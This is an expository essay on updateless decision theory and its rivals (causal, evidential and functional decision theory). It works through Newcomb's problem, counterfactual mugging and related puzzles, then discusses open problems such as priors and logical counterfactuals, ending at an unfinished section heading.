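# Updateless decision theory and worst-case learning theory: how far imprecise probability reproduces policy selection

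## What are Newcomb-like problems, and why do they divide decision theories?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. The standard advice is to maximise expected utility, which means choosing the option with the highest total value when each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. This advice becomes ambiguous in a Newcomb-like problem, because someone has predicted how the agent will behave and arranged the outcomes based on that prediction. The result depends on both the prediction and the act, and theorists disagree about which probabilities to use when calculating expected utility.

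Two theories offer ways to handle such problems. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent should choose the best overall plan according to its initial beliefs and follow it whatever it later sees. In infra-Bayesianism, a newer theory of learning, an agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and judges each plan by its worst case.

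### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original puzzle in 1960, and Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

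| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever option the agent takes. One-boxers find the million with probability p, so one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 on average. Two-boxers always get the $1,000 and find the million only when the predictor is wrong, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000 on average. At p = 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. One-boxing has the higher average whenever p exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than chance. Neal (2026), who defends two-boxing, calculates this threshold in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. If the large prize is only ten times the small one, the threshold is 0.55.

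The argument for two-boxing doesn't depend on the value of p. The predictor has already acted, and nothing the agent does now will change what is in the boxes. Two-boxing brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates because it is $1,000 better in each column of the table.

But dominance reasoning can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she had better not study. She forgets that studying changes her chance of passing. Comparing options within each possible state, such as passing or failing, is safe only when the states are independent of the options, and "independent" can mean two things. The contents of Newcomb's box are causally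 independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it, since learning that someone has one-boxed should make anybody more confident that the box was full. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split between the two main decision theories to the different kinds of independence they require.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Write a for the action, s for the hidden state of the world (here, whether the box is full) and U(a, s) for the payoff. In the notation of Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, the two theories then differ in a single term. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the action that maximises

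Σₛ P(s | a) · U(a, s),

where P(s | a) is the probability of s given that the agent does a. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to maximise

Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s),

on the understanding that s is something the action cannot affect. An EDT agent treats its own action as evidence about the state. A CDT agent evaluates the action as if someone had reached in from outside and set it, an operation known as an intervention, and so its belief about s stays where it was.

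In Newcomb's problem, P(full | one-box) is the predictor's accuracy, p, and P(full | two-box) is 1 − p. EDT uses these probabilities as the weights in the averages above, so an EDT agent one-boxes whenever p > 0.5005. For CDT, let q be the agent's probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The second is always $1,000 more, so a CDT agent takes both boxes regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

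One-boxers point out that people who one-box mostly leave with a million, while people who two-box mostly leave with a thousand. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor offered the one-boxers better boxes, so their winnings don't show that they chose better. Schwarz adds an argument about a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which option pays more. The friend would signal "both" whether the box was empty or full, so the agent knows the advice without the friend.

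EDT also has an awkward case. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking has utility 1 and cancer has utility −10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 for an agent that smokes and 0.2 for one that doesn't. The evidential value of smoking is then 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) = −2. The EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the gene, even though smoking is harmless. The CDT agent smokes and gets 1 more than it would by abstaining, whether or not it has the gene.

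Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing; by 2020, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, the shares were 39.0% and 31.2%. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) attributes the dispute partly to debaters who often declare one theory better than another without saying what they are measuring. The choice of measure matters because an agent's average winnings depend on whether one counts from before the prediction or after it.

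Neal asks how a predictor could work. A predictor that sorted people into categories and knew how each category had chosen in the past could exceed 0.5005 accuracy without exotic technology, and Neal thinks two-boxing is clearly right in that case. If a philosophy student knows that the predictor relies on her subject and that philosophy students usually two-box, she can work out that the box is empty. Even EDT then recommends taking both, because the p in the formula has to be her own probability given everything she knows. The only mechanism Neal sees for near-perfect accuracy is a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts. A participant then cannot tell whether she is the person or the simulation, and the simulation's choice causally affects whether the predictor fills the box. Neal argues that CDT recommends one-boxing too in this case.

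### Plans made before, actions chosen after

The agent in Newcomb's problem learns nothing between hearing the rules and choosing. In most decisions, an agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing the evidence. It then makes an observation, updates the prior to a posterior, and takes an action. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The agent can therefore either pick a policy using the prior, or wait for the observation and pick an action using the posterior.

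Choosing a policy before seeing the evidence usually leads to the same actions as updating on the evidence and then choosing. For example, suppose an agent thinks rain is 50% likely and will hear a forecast that is right 80% of the time. Carrying an umbrella loses 3 units of utility, and getting soaked loses 10. Under either approach, the agent carries the umbrella only if the forecast is for rain.

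```
start
├── forecast of rain (0.5): chance of rain is now 0.8
│   ├── take the umbrella: −3
│   └── leave it: 0.8 × (−10) = −8
└── forecast of dry weather (0.5): chance of rain is now 0.2
    ├── take the umbrella: −3
    └── leave it: 0.2 × (−10) = −2
```

An agent who waits for the forecast will take the umbrella if it predicts rain and leave it if it predicts dry weather. An agent who plans ahead compares four policies. Always taking the umbrella is worth −3, and never taking it is worth −5. Following the forecast is worth 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × (−2) = −2.5, and doing the opposite is worth −5.5. The best policy is therefore to follow the forecast, which is what the waiting agent does.

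The reason is visible in the formula. If o is an observation and π(o) the action that the policy π assigns to it, the value of the policy is

Σₒ P(o) · V(π(o) | o),

with V(π(o) | o) for the expected payoff of that action once the agent has seen o. Each action appears in one term only, and the weights P(o) are the same for every policy. To make the sum as large as possible, the agent need only make each term as large as possible.

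This separation fails when a predictor predicts the agent's policy. The weight P(o) becomes P(o | π), so what the agent would do on one branch can change how likely that branch is. It can also change the payoff on a different branch. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that would pay after one result of a coin toss gets a reward after the other.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a case of the first kind in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A researcher who can predict a trading program may release a virus that will cost the program $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only when confident that the program will pay. Suppose the prediction is right nine times in ten. A program whose policy is to pay is attacked with probability 0.9 and loses $90 million on average. A program whose policy is to refuse is attacked with probability 0.1 and loses $15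 million on average, so refusing is much the better policy. Yet once the virus has arrived, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so a program that reasons from its posterior pays, whether it follows CDT or EDT. With these stakes, the best policy differs from the best action once the virus has arrived whenever the researcher's accuracy is above 60%.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that choosing policies is the better method. An agent that chooses among policies can always choose to react to each observation as it comes, but an agent that only reacts to each observation cannot always imitate the best policy. The argument is sound if agents are judged by their average winnings under the prior. Someone who thinks a rational agent should act on what it now knows will want another measure, and will say that the program facing the virus is wasting $50 million.

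Even a CDT agent will pay to commit itself to one-boxing if it can do so early enough. Everitt and colleagues add a contract to Newcomb's problem that costs $300,000 and binds the agent to pay $2,000 if it two-boxes. Under the contract, two-boxing brings $1,000 less than one-boxing, so the agent will one-box, and the predictor will foresee this. A CDT agent buys the contract if it is offered before the prediction, but declines it if it is offered afterwards.

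### One action as evidence, or a whole policy

EDT is ambiguous when decisions come in sequence. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that alternates between acting and receiving percepts. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the next percept and π the agent's plan for later steps. An action-evidential agent predicts the next percept with P(e | h, a). A policy-evidential agent uses P(e | h, a, π), so it counts what it would do later as evidence about the world now.

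Their example replaces the smoking gene with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents carry it. Untreated illness reduces utility by 10, seeing a doctor who can cure it reduces utility by 4, and petting a kitten adds 1. The agent must decide whether to see the doctor before it might meet a kitten. With a 50% chance of infection, going untreated loses 5 in expectation, so seeing the doctor is better unless that chance falls below about 40%. The policy-evidential agent notes at the outset that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign of health, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws that inference only if it meets a kitten, after it has already decided to see the doctor.

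CDT does not split in this way. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all of an agent's future actions gives the same probabilities for the next percept as intervening on the next action alone, because an intervention carries no evidence about its causes. Their result treats a policy as a list of separate actions, so it does not rule out a causal agent that one-boxes by choosing a policy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the agent's decision rule as a separate variable that causally affects both the action and the predictor's prediction. An agent that intervenes on the rule therefore changes the prediction too, and one-boxes by causal reasoning.

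The policy-evidential agent also fails to arrive at the policy that is best by the prior. It takes its whole future plan into account, but it still conditions on the history h. If it can look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing, it will refuse, because it knows that it would two-box after seeing the contents. In an exercise by Schwarz, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents unless the agent pays £100,000. If the predictor is 95% accurate, an EDT agent expects £950,000 if it stays ignorant and £51,000 if it learns the contents and then two-boxes, so it pays. An agent that could keep to the policy of one-boxing would have no reason to avoid the information.

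*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, by Brittany Gelb, makes the policy-level answer exact. It defines a Newcomb-like problem as a rule that takes a policy and the observations so far and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. The optimal policy is the one with the lowest expected loss under the distribution that policy produces. This definition assumes that the rule is known. Learning the rule from experience is harder because the agent is part of the world it is learning about. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the originators of infra-Bayesianism, explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent can only work with hypotheses simpler than itself, so no hypothesis it considers can contain a full copy of the agent, or a predictor that runs one. Infra-Bayesianism therefore lets a hypothesis leave some things unspecified. In the simplest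 case, the hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Kosoy said in the same interview that the theory "basically solves all the paradoxes", including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. Can an agent that learns with such imprecise beliefs, and guards against the worst case they allow, recover the policy that is best by the prior?

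## What does updateless decision theory tell an agent to do?

Wei Dai's first version of the updateless rule, UDT1.0, appeared in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Its agent does not update on its observations, but it chooses one output at a time. In 2010 Dai found a case in which such an agent fails to coordinate with its own copy, and changed the rule so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once. This second version is called UDT1.1.

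### Choosing the output of a program

Dai describes the agent as a program, S. Its input X is a string containing all the agent's memories and sense data, and its output Y is the decision. To compare two outputs, the agent works out what would follow if S returned each one on input X. Given input X, every program that calls S, or a subroutine that always gives the same answers as S, would receive the same output. This includes a predictor that runs a copy of the agent, so the prediction depends on the agent's choice even though the predictor acted first.

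Dai also models the world as a program, which contains S. The agent doesn't know which program the world is, so it keeps a list of candidates. Running a candidate produces an execution history, a complete record of what happens, and the agent's utility function scores these histories. Since the agent can rarely prove which histories its output would lead to, Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns them probabilities. Dai leaves open how this subroutine would work.

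McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, turned this description into formulas. On input X, a UDT1.0 agent gives each output Y the value

EUₓ(Y) = Σₕ M(X, Y, h) · U(h)

and returns the output with the highest value. Here h stands for a combination of histories, one for each candidate program, U(h) is its utility, and M(X, Y, h) is the probability the intuition assigns to h if the agent returns Y on input X.

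The formula uses the input X only to mark which output the agent is considering. A Bayesian agent that received X would discard every world in which X never occurs and rescale the probabilities of the rest, whereas a UDT1.0 agent keeps every world at its original probability. Worlds that its output on X cannot affect add the same amount to every option's expected utility, so they don't change which option is best. But a world in which X never occurs can still affect the choice if something in it depends on what S would have returned on X.

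Often this makes no difference to behaviour. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. The agent must give the probability of red before each draw, and a logarithmic rule scores its forecasts. The agent uses its answer to the input "one red ball so far" only in orderings of the ten balls that begin with red, and the second ball is also red in 4/9 of these. The average logarithmic score is highest when the stated probability equals the true frequency, so the best answer is 4/9. A Bayesian who updates on the first red ball gives the same answer. As with the umbrella and the forecast, no branch depends on what the agent does in another.

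### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the standard case in which the branches do depend on each other in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor, by convention called Omega, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. Omega is honest and its predictions are reliable. It now tells the agent all this, adds that the coin came up heads, and asks for the money. (Nesov had the sides of the coin the other way round. Dai's version has become common too, and the calculations here follow it.)

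| Policy | If heads | If tails | Average by the prior | Average after seeing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 more than refusing under the prior, but $100 less under the posterior, after the agent has seen heads. EDT and CDT agents both refuse at that point, because paying would neither cause them to receive the $10,000 nor be evidence that they will. The UDT agent pays because Omega's prediction on the tails branch depends on what S returns when the input is heads.

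The agents disagree only about q, the weight to put on heads. Paying is better when −100q + 10,000(1 − q) is above zero, which means q is below about 0.99. The UDT agent uses its prior, q = 0.5, while an agent that updates on the coin uses q = 1.

Omega doesn't need to be a perfect predictor. If it is right with probability p, the expected value under the prior is −$50 + p × $5,000 for paying and (1 − p) × $5,000 for refusing, so paying is better whenever p exceeds 0.505.

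### Two copies that must give different answers

Counterfactual mugging contains only one decision, so it cannot show whether an agent should choose its outputs one at a time or all together. Dai had assumed that an agent that chose each output well would arrive at the best policy. A coordination problem from 2010 is a counterexample. Omega copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

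To apply the UDT1.0 formula, copy 1 has to estimate what copy 2 would do if copy 1 returned A. If it expects copy 2 to match its choice, then A leads to two As and B leads to two Bs, both of which are worth nothing. If it expects copy 2 to do the opposite, then A and B are equally good, and it may as well return A. But copy 2 runs the same program, so it reasons the same way and also returns A, and the copies again get nothing.

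A UDT1.1 agent sets its input aside at first. In McAllister's notation, f is a map from inputs to outputs, in other words a policy, and its value is

EU(f) = Σₕ M(f, h) · U(h),

where M(f, h) is the prior probability of the histories h if the agent implements f. The agent finds the map f* with the highest value, and only then looks at its input and returns f*(X). For the two copies there are four maps.

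| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two maps tie for the best. The calculation up to this point doesn't depend on the input, so both copies do the same calculation and break the tie the same way. If they choose the third row, copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and each gets $10.

UDT1.0 can succeed if its mathematical intuition makes copy 1 assume that copy 2 will return B, and copy 2 assume that copy 1 will return A. But then whoever wrote the intuition has done the coordinating, and could just as easily have done it badly. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20, and Omega pays only if the agent would have made the same request after the other result. An agent that expects its other self to ask for $10 does best to ask for $10 too, so the expectation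 is self-fulfilling. An agent that compares maps from results to requests sees that asking for $20 after either result earns $20, and picks that map.

*UDT1.01*, a 2024 post that reviews this history, explains the flaw in terms of game theory. The versions of an agent in different situations are like players who all want the same thing. Such players can be in a Nash equilibrium, where none of them gains by changing their own move alone, even though another combination of moves would be better for everyone. To be sure of getting the best combination, someone has to choose all the moves together. But the number of policies to compare grows quickly with the number of steps. With two actions at each step and two possible observations after it, ten steps give 1,023 points at which the agent may have to act, and hence 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits.

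### Close relatives

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, resembles UDT most closely. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, gives a simplified formula for it:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(F = a)) · U(o),

where o is an outcome, F is the output of the agent's decision function and do(F = a) means that one intervenes to set that output to a. CDT intervenes on the act itself. Because FDT intervenes one step further back, the change spreads to everything that computes the same function, including a twin or a simulation in a predictor's head. Causal effects of the act count as well. A correlation that runs through neither route does not, so an FDT agent in the smoking example would smoke.

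Like UDT, FDT has an agent decide for every instance of its algorithm, and both theories need an account of what would follow if a fixed function had a different output. In its original form, FDT is closer to UDT1.0 than to UDT1.1. MacDermott and colleagues note in a footnote that it selects the function's output for the current observation, but for simplicity they treat it as choosing the whole decision rule. Without that simplification, FDT would seem to have the same trouble with the two copies as UDT1.0.

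The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed cohesive expected utility theory in 2010, without starting from programs. The agent works out which overall plan has the highest expected utility by its initial beliefs and does what that plan prescribes now. UDT1.1 also chooses a plan using the prior. Unlike Dai's formula, Meacham's theory excludes plans that would make every possible prediction wrong. For example, suppose Newcomb's boxes are both transparent and the predictor puts a million dollars in the second one if and only if it predicts one-boxing. If the agent plans to one-box only when the million is missing, either prediction will be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to change the problem so that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, a question that has an answer whatever the agent's plan is.

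Barnett proposes policy-based causal decision theory. It considers only physical causes, but the agent intervenes on its policy, here a mapping from decision problems to actions, and so one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Barnett prefers this to FDT because the agent only has to suppose something false, that it had a different decision procedure, rather than something contradictory, that a given function returned a different output from its actual one. As in UDT, the agent doesn't condition on its observations.

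Some critics think this gives the agent too much control. They might say that an agent has a policy but can choose only acts. Barnett answers that a policy is just a collection of problem-act pairs, so anyone who grants that the agent freely chooses an act in each problem has granted that it can choose among policies.

### Separating updatelessness from dependence

These theories vary in two respects, which MacDermott and colleagues separate using mechanised causal graphs, where the decision and the decision rule are different nodes. The first is whether the agent updates. An updating agent evaluates its decision given its observations, while an updateless agent evaluates its decision rule without conditioning on them. An agent needs both changes to become updateless, because one that compares rules but still conditions on its observations will nearly always act as it would by comparing decisions.

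Second, the theories differ in what they mean by an outcome "depending" on the choice. An evidential theory conditions on the choice, while a causal theory intervenes on it in a graph of physical causes. A functional theory also intervenes, but in a graph that includes logical connections, so changing the agent's decision rule also changes the rule of anyone who runs the same code. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories.

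| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| Updating version of FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

The answers in the middle column depend only on whether the theory is updateless. An EDT agent that can see the million learns nothing more from its choice, so it takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent that takes both boxes when it sees the million averages $11,000, while one that sticks to one-boxing on a full box averages $990,010. Counterfactual mugging divides the theories the same way, and only agents following the three updateless theories pay.

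The last column depends only on the notion of dependence, because the agent in this problem has nothing to observe. The agent plays against an identical copy. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. If the copy cooperates with probability r regardless of what the agent does, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth 2r + 1, so a CDT agent defects. Choosing a policy instead of an action doesn't change this, because changing one machine's policy has no physical effect on the other machine. An FDT agent cooperates because it treats both policies as products of the same code.

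Calling an agent "policy-based" does not settle whether a change in its policy also changes its twin's. Barnett reads the twin case as one where the other player has the same decision function whichever function the agent adopts, so a policy-based causal agent has reason to cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues treat a change of policy as a change in one physical machine, so on their account the agent defects.

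Updatelessness can also stop EDT from paying for good news. *UDT1.01* retells a problem in which a house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cost the owner $10,000. Omega knows whether the termites are there, and sends a letter asking for $100 if either the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both. An EDT agent that has received the letter reasons that the house has termites if it refuses and doesn't if it pays, so it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether the termites are there. A policy of paying costs 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $199 on average, while a policy of refusing costs $100. Updateless EDT compares these two averages and refuses, as UDT does.

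Dai's theory is updateless, but it is less clear which notion of dependence it uses. According to MacDermott and colleagues, Dai meant it to be evidential, with the agent reasoning about the output of an algorithm, but they think its intended notion of dependence coincides with FDT's. They also expect updateless EDT to differ from FDT only in cases that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking example. If they are right, the choice between evidential and logical dependence has little effect on what an updateless agent does, and the remaining dispute is about updatelessness.

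### Should the agent pay once it has seen the coin?

Nesov designed counterfactual mugging to make refusal as tempting as possible. An agent that pays loses $100 and gets nothing in return. The coin is deterministic, so no version of the agent in another quantum branch gets the prize. Omega will never return, so a reputation for paying is useless. The agent learns of the game only after the toss, so it could not have committed to paying beforehand.

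Wolfgang Schwarz raises the corresponding objection to FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using the transparent boxes. An agent that sees a million dollars in the second box is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both. Under FDT, what the agent sees is irrelevant, and it should leave the $1,000. One-boxers mostly end up rich in this problem, but an agent who pays in counterfactual mugging does not, so the objection is stronger there.

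This rests on a view that *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) attributes to standard decision theory in general: an agent must judge its options from the perspective it has when it decides. From that perspective, tails didn't happen.

Defenders of paying reply that the standard theories are then dynamically inconsistent. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz defines dynamic consistency as the requirement that a plan be rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. A plan is choosable if it would be rational to pick it from all the possible plans, assuming one would carry it out. It is implementable if, at each point, it would be rational to do what it prescribes. For an EDT agent, or a CDT agent asked before Omega makes its prediction, "pay on heads" is choosable but not implementable, and the reverse is true of "refuse on heads". An updateless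 agent satisfies the requirement automatically, because it judges the same plans by the same prior at every point.

An updating agent would pay in advance to avoid this failure. Nesov imagines a contract under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega. Once the contract is in force, even an updating agent pays Omega the $100. As with the contract in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent buys this one only before the prediction, when it would pay up to $4,950. An EDT agent would still buy it after the prediction, as long as it hasn't seen the coin, because it regards its commitment as evidence of what Omega predicted. *UDT1.01* concludes that an agent that can modify itself and expects problems of this kind will replace a decision procedure that fails in this way, so one might as well start with a procedure the agent would keep.

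This is a good argument for being an agent that pays. It becomes an argument for paying only if we add the principle that when it is rational to commit oneself to something, it is rational to act as though one had. Barnett discusses a counterexample to this principle, with a set-up due to the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who filled in a form last year gets $100 off, but the agent can't remember whether it did. Filling in the form and joining gains $50, and joining without the form loses $50. If the agent thinks it filled in the form with probability p, joining is worth $(100p − 50), so it should join only if p is at least 0.5. But the best plan was to fill in the form and join, and an agent that blindly followed that plan would join however small p was.

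The principle is therefore false in general, but the gym differs from Omega's game. The gym's discount depends on whether a form exists, and resolving now to fill in forms won't produce one, whereas Omega's prize depends only on what the agent would do when asked. An updateless agent can handle both cases. If something outside the policy's control settled whether the form was filled in, p is part of the prior and the agent joins only when p is high enough.

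Readers of Nesov's post looked for cases closer to ordinary life. One imagined that while you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Most people would feel they owed it, and another commenter noted that the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. But you will go on living next to Bob and may want him to do such things again, which gives you a reason to repay him that you don't have with Omega. The prize also doesn't depend on your willingness to repay Bob, whereas Omega pays only if it predicts you would pay.

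Another objection is that an agent may have no more reason to prepare for Omega than for "No-mega", a rival predictor who gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega. If an updateless agent meets No-mega with probability n and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth (1 − n) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth n × $10,000, so it should pay only if n is below about 0.33. The recommendation to pay therefore depends on a prior that makes Omega sufficiently more likely than No-mega, and UDT by itself doesn't supply that prior.

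The two sides agree on every figure, so neither can refute the other by calculation. Someone who updates can say that it was good to be disposed to pay but is still a mistake to pay. The updateless agent gives the tails branch the weight it had before the toss, reasoning that its choice still helps determine the outcome there. *UDT1.01* notes that such links between branches arise not only from predictors but also in worst-case reasoning, where an imagined adversary reacts to the agent's plan, and counterfactual mugging can be written as a problem of that kind.

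## What does updateless decision theory leave undefined?

UDT1.1 ranks policies using M, the probability of each possible history under a policy. Dai left M to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". Specifying M requires a prior over possible worlds, an account of what would happen under policies the agent will not adopt, and probabilities for mathematical facts the agent has not yet worked out. In the standard puzzles, the problem description supplies all three.

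### A prior that evidence cannot correct

Bayesian agents with different priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, as long as none of them ruled out the truth at the start, but updateless agents with different priors may never come to act alike. Abram Demski (*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, 2024) imagines an agent that might have ended up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and reward any agent whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings. Suppose the reward is $100,000, and that on Earth the agent will play Omega's game, in which paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing.

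| Prior probability of Lizard World | Value of a policy of paying Omega | Value of a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $4,455 | $10,000 |
| 0.01 | $4,900.50 | $1,000 |

Both agents then observe that they are on Earth, not in Lizard World. The first refuses to pay Omega and the second pays, and neither will change its mind however long it lives there. An agent that updated would drop Lizard World from its calculations as soon as it observed that it was on Earth.

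Demski also has Omega come back every week with the same offer about the same coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100 each week, forever. Had it come up heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which it predicted payment. Under the agent's prior, if it values every dollar equally, paying has an expected value of $4,950 in the hundredth week, just as in the first. By then the agent has handed over $10,000 and has known for nearly two years how the coin fell.

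A defender of UDT can reply that the agent departs from what looks best on its own branch only when its prior gives it a good reason. Demski answers that such a reason is only as good as the prior. When we apply UDT to a puzzle, we assume the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the story. A realistic agent would have to learn that it was facing Omega, and for that it needs a broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, which gives some probability to every computable world and more to simpler ones. But a prior that broad will contain many Lizard Worlds.

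One remedy is to let the agent update late. At time t it would follow UDT using the beliefs it held at some earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. Such an agent eventually takes account of everything it has seen, so it comes to disregard the lizards and stops paying on the old coin. If f grows slowly enough, it can still pay when Omega tosses a new coin each week, because the beliefs it uses don't yet reflect the latest toss. However, the agent is dynamically inconsistent, because it expects to update and so has a reason to bind itself not to. Alternatively, one could keep UDT and limit how strongly the prior links one branch to another. Demski compares this to the common assumption in learning theory that no single mistake is fatal. The world may not satisfy that assumption, but without it nobody can show that exploring is worthwhile.

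Others would revise the prior. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), an agent that becomes aware of a possibility it had never conceived of changes its prior and reevaluates its plan. One of the originators of that idea, replying to Demski's post, added that reflection on how to set priors could also prompt a revision. Demski also discusses a proposal in which the hypotheses in the prior bargain with each other over the policy. A hypothesis as greedy as Lizard World might then get less than its probability would suggest. But this is hard to apply to a single counterfactual mugging, since the branch that pays gets nothing in return and has no reason to bargain.

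Each of these proposals gives up some updatelessness or restricts the prior, and none identifies the right prior. Martín Soto concluded in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because of such "trapped priors". Demski's 2026 summary, also titled *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, still describes UDT as a theory that "in some senses, does not learn".

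Demski pointed out in 2024 that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would leave its own decision rule alone. It was therefore only a conjecture that a rational agent would choose to be updateless, on the grounds that any other agent has an incentive to rewrite itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic stability results for several versions of UDT. Even a complete proof would not settle which prior to start with, so an agent could keep its rule and still obey the lizards because of its prior.

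### Supposing that a program returned something else

Even if everyone agrees on the prior, the agent must still compare its policy with the alternatives. Let S be a program that returns "one-box". To see that this is the better answer, the agent has to work out what would happen if S returned "two-box". But the output of a program on a given input is a mathematical fact, so this supposition is mathematically false, like 2 + 2 = 5. Classical logic doesn't help, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Conditional probability doesn't help either, because P(outcome | S returns "two-box") is undefined when the condition has probability zero.

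These questions are called logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein named them and policy selection as the two insights that pointed to promising research. FDT relies on logical counterfactuals as heavily as UDT does, and Kosoy considers FDT ill-defined.

An agent can go wrong even in a choice as easy as taking $5 or $10. Suppose it believes that taking the $10 would leave it $10 poorer. It takes the $5, so it never finds out what taking the $10 would bring and never corrects its belief. In ordinary logic, "if I take the $10, I lose $10" is even true of this agent, because an "if" statement counts as true when its first half is false.

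An agent can escape this trap by exploring, which means occasionally choosing at random. Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, relies on exploration for this purpose, but also describes a problem called Troll Bridge in which it backfires. The agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge deliberately. If it crosses while exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and it gets 0. The argument that the agent will stay put goes as follows:

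1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to 0.
2. Its best policy is then to stay, so if it does cross, it must be exploring.
3. The troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent explores, so crossing does lead to 0.
4. The agent has now shown that if "crossing leads to 0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a sufficiently strong formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. So the agent proves that crossing leads to 0, and stays.

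It therefore gets 5 when it could have 10, even if it initially favoured crossing the bridge. Demski offers this argument as a sketch, and Paul Christiano doubted in a comment that the proof would work if most of the agent's initial beliefs strongly favoured crossing. Demski replied that the theorem prover's results would soon override those beliefs, but agreed that the argument needed more checking.

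*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists the definition of logical counterfactuals among the theory's unsolved problems, most of which it calls "wide open". Dai adds that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code. Humans can't, so it is unclear how they should reason about whose decisions match their own.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

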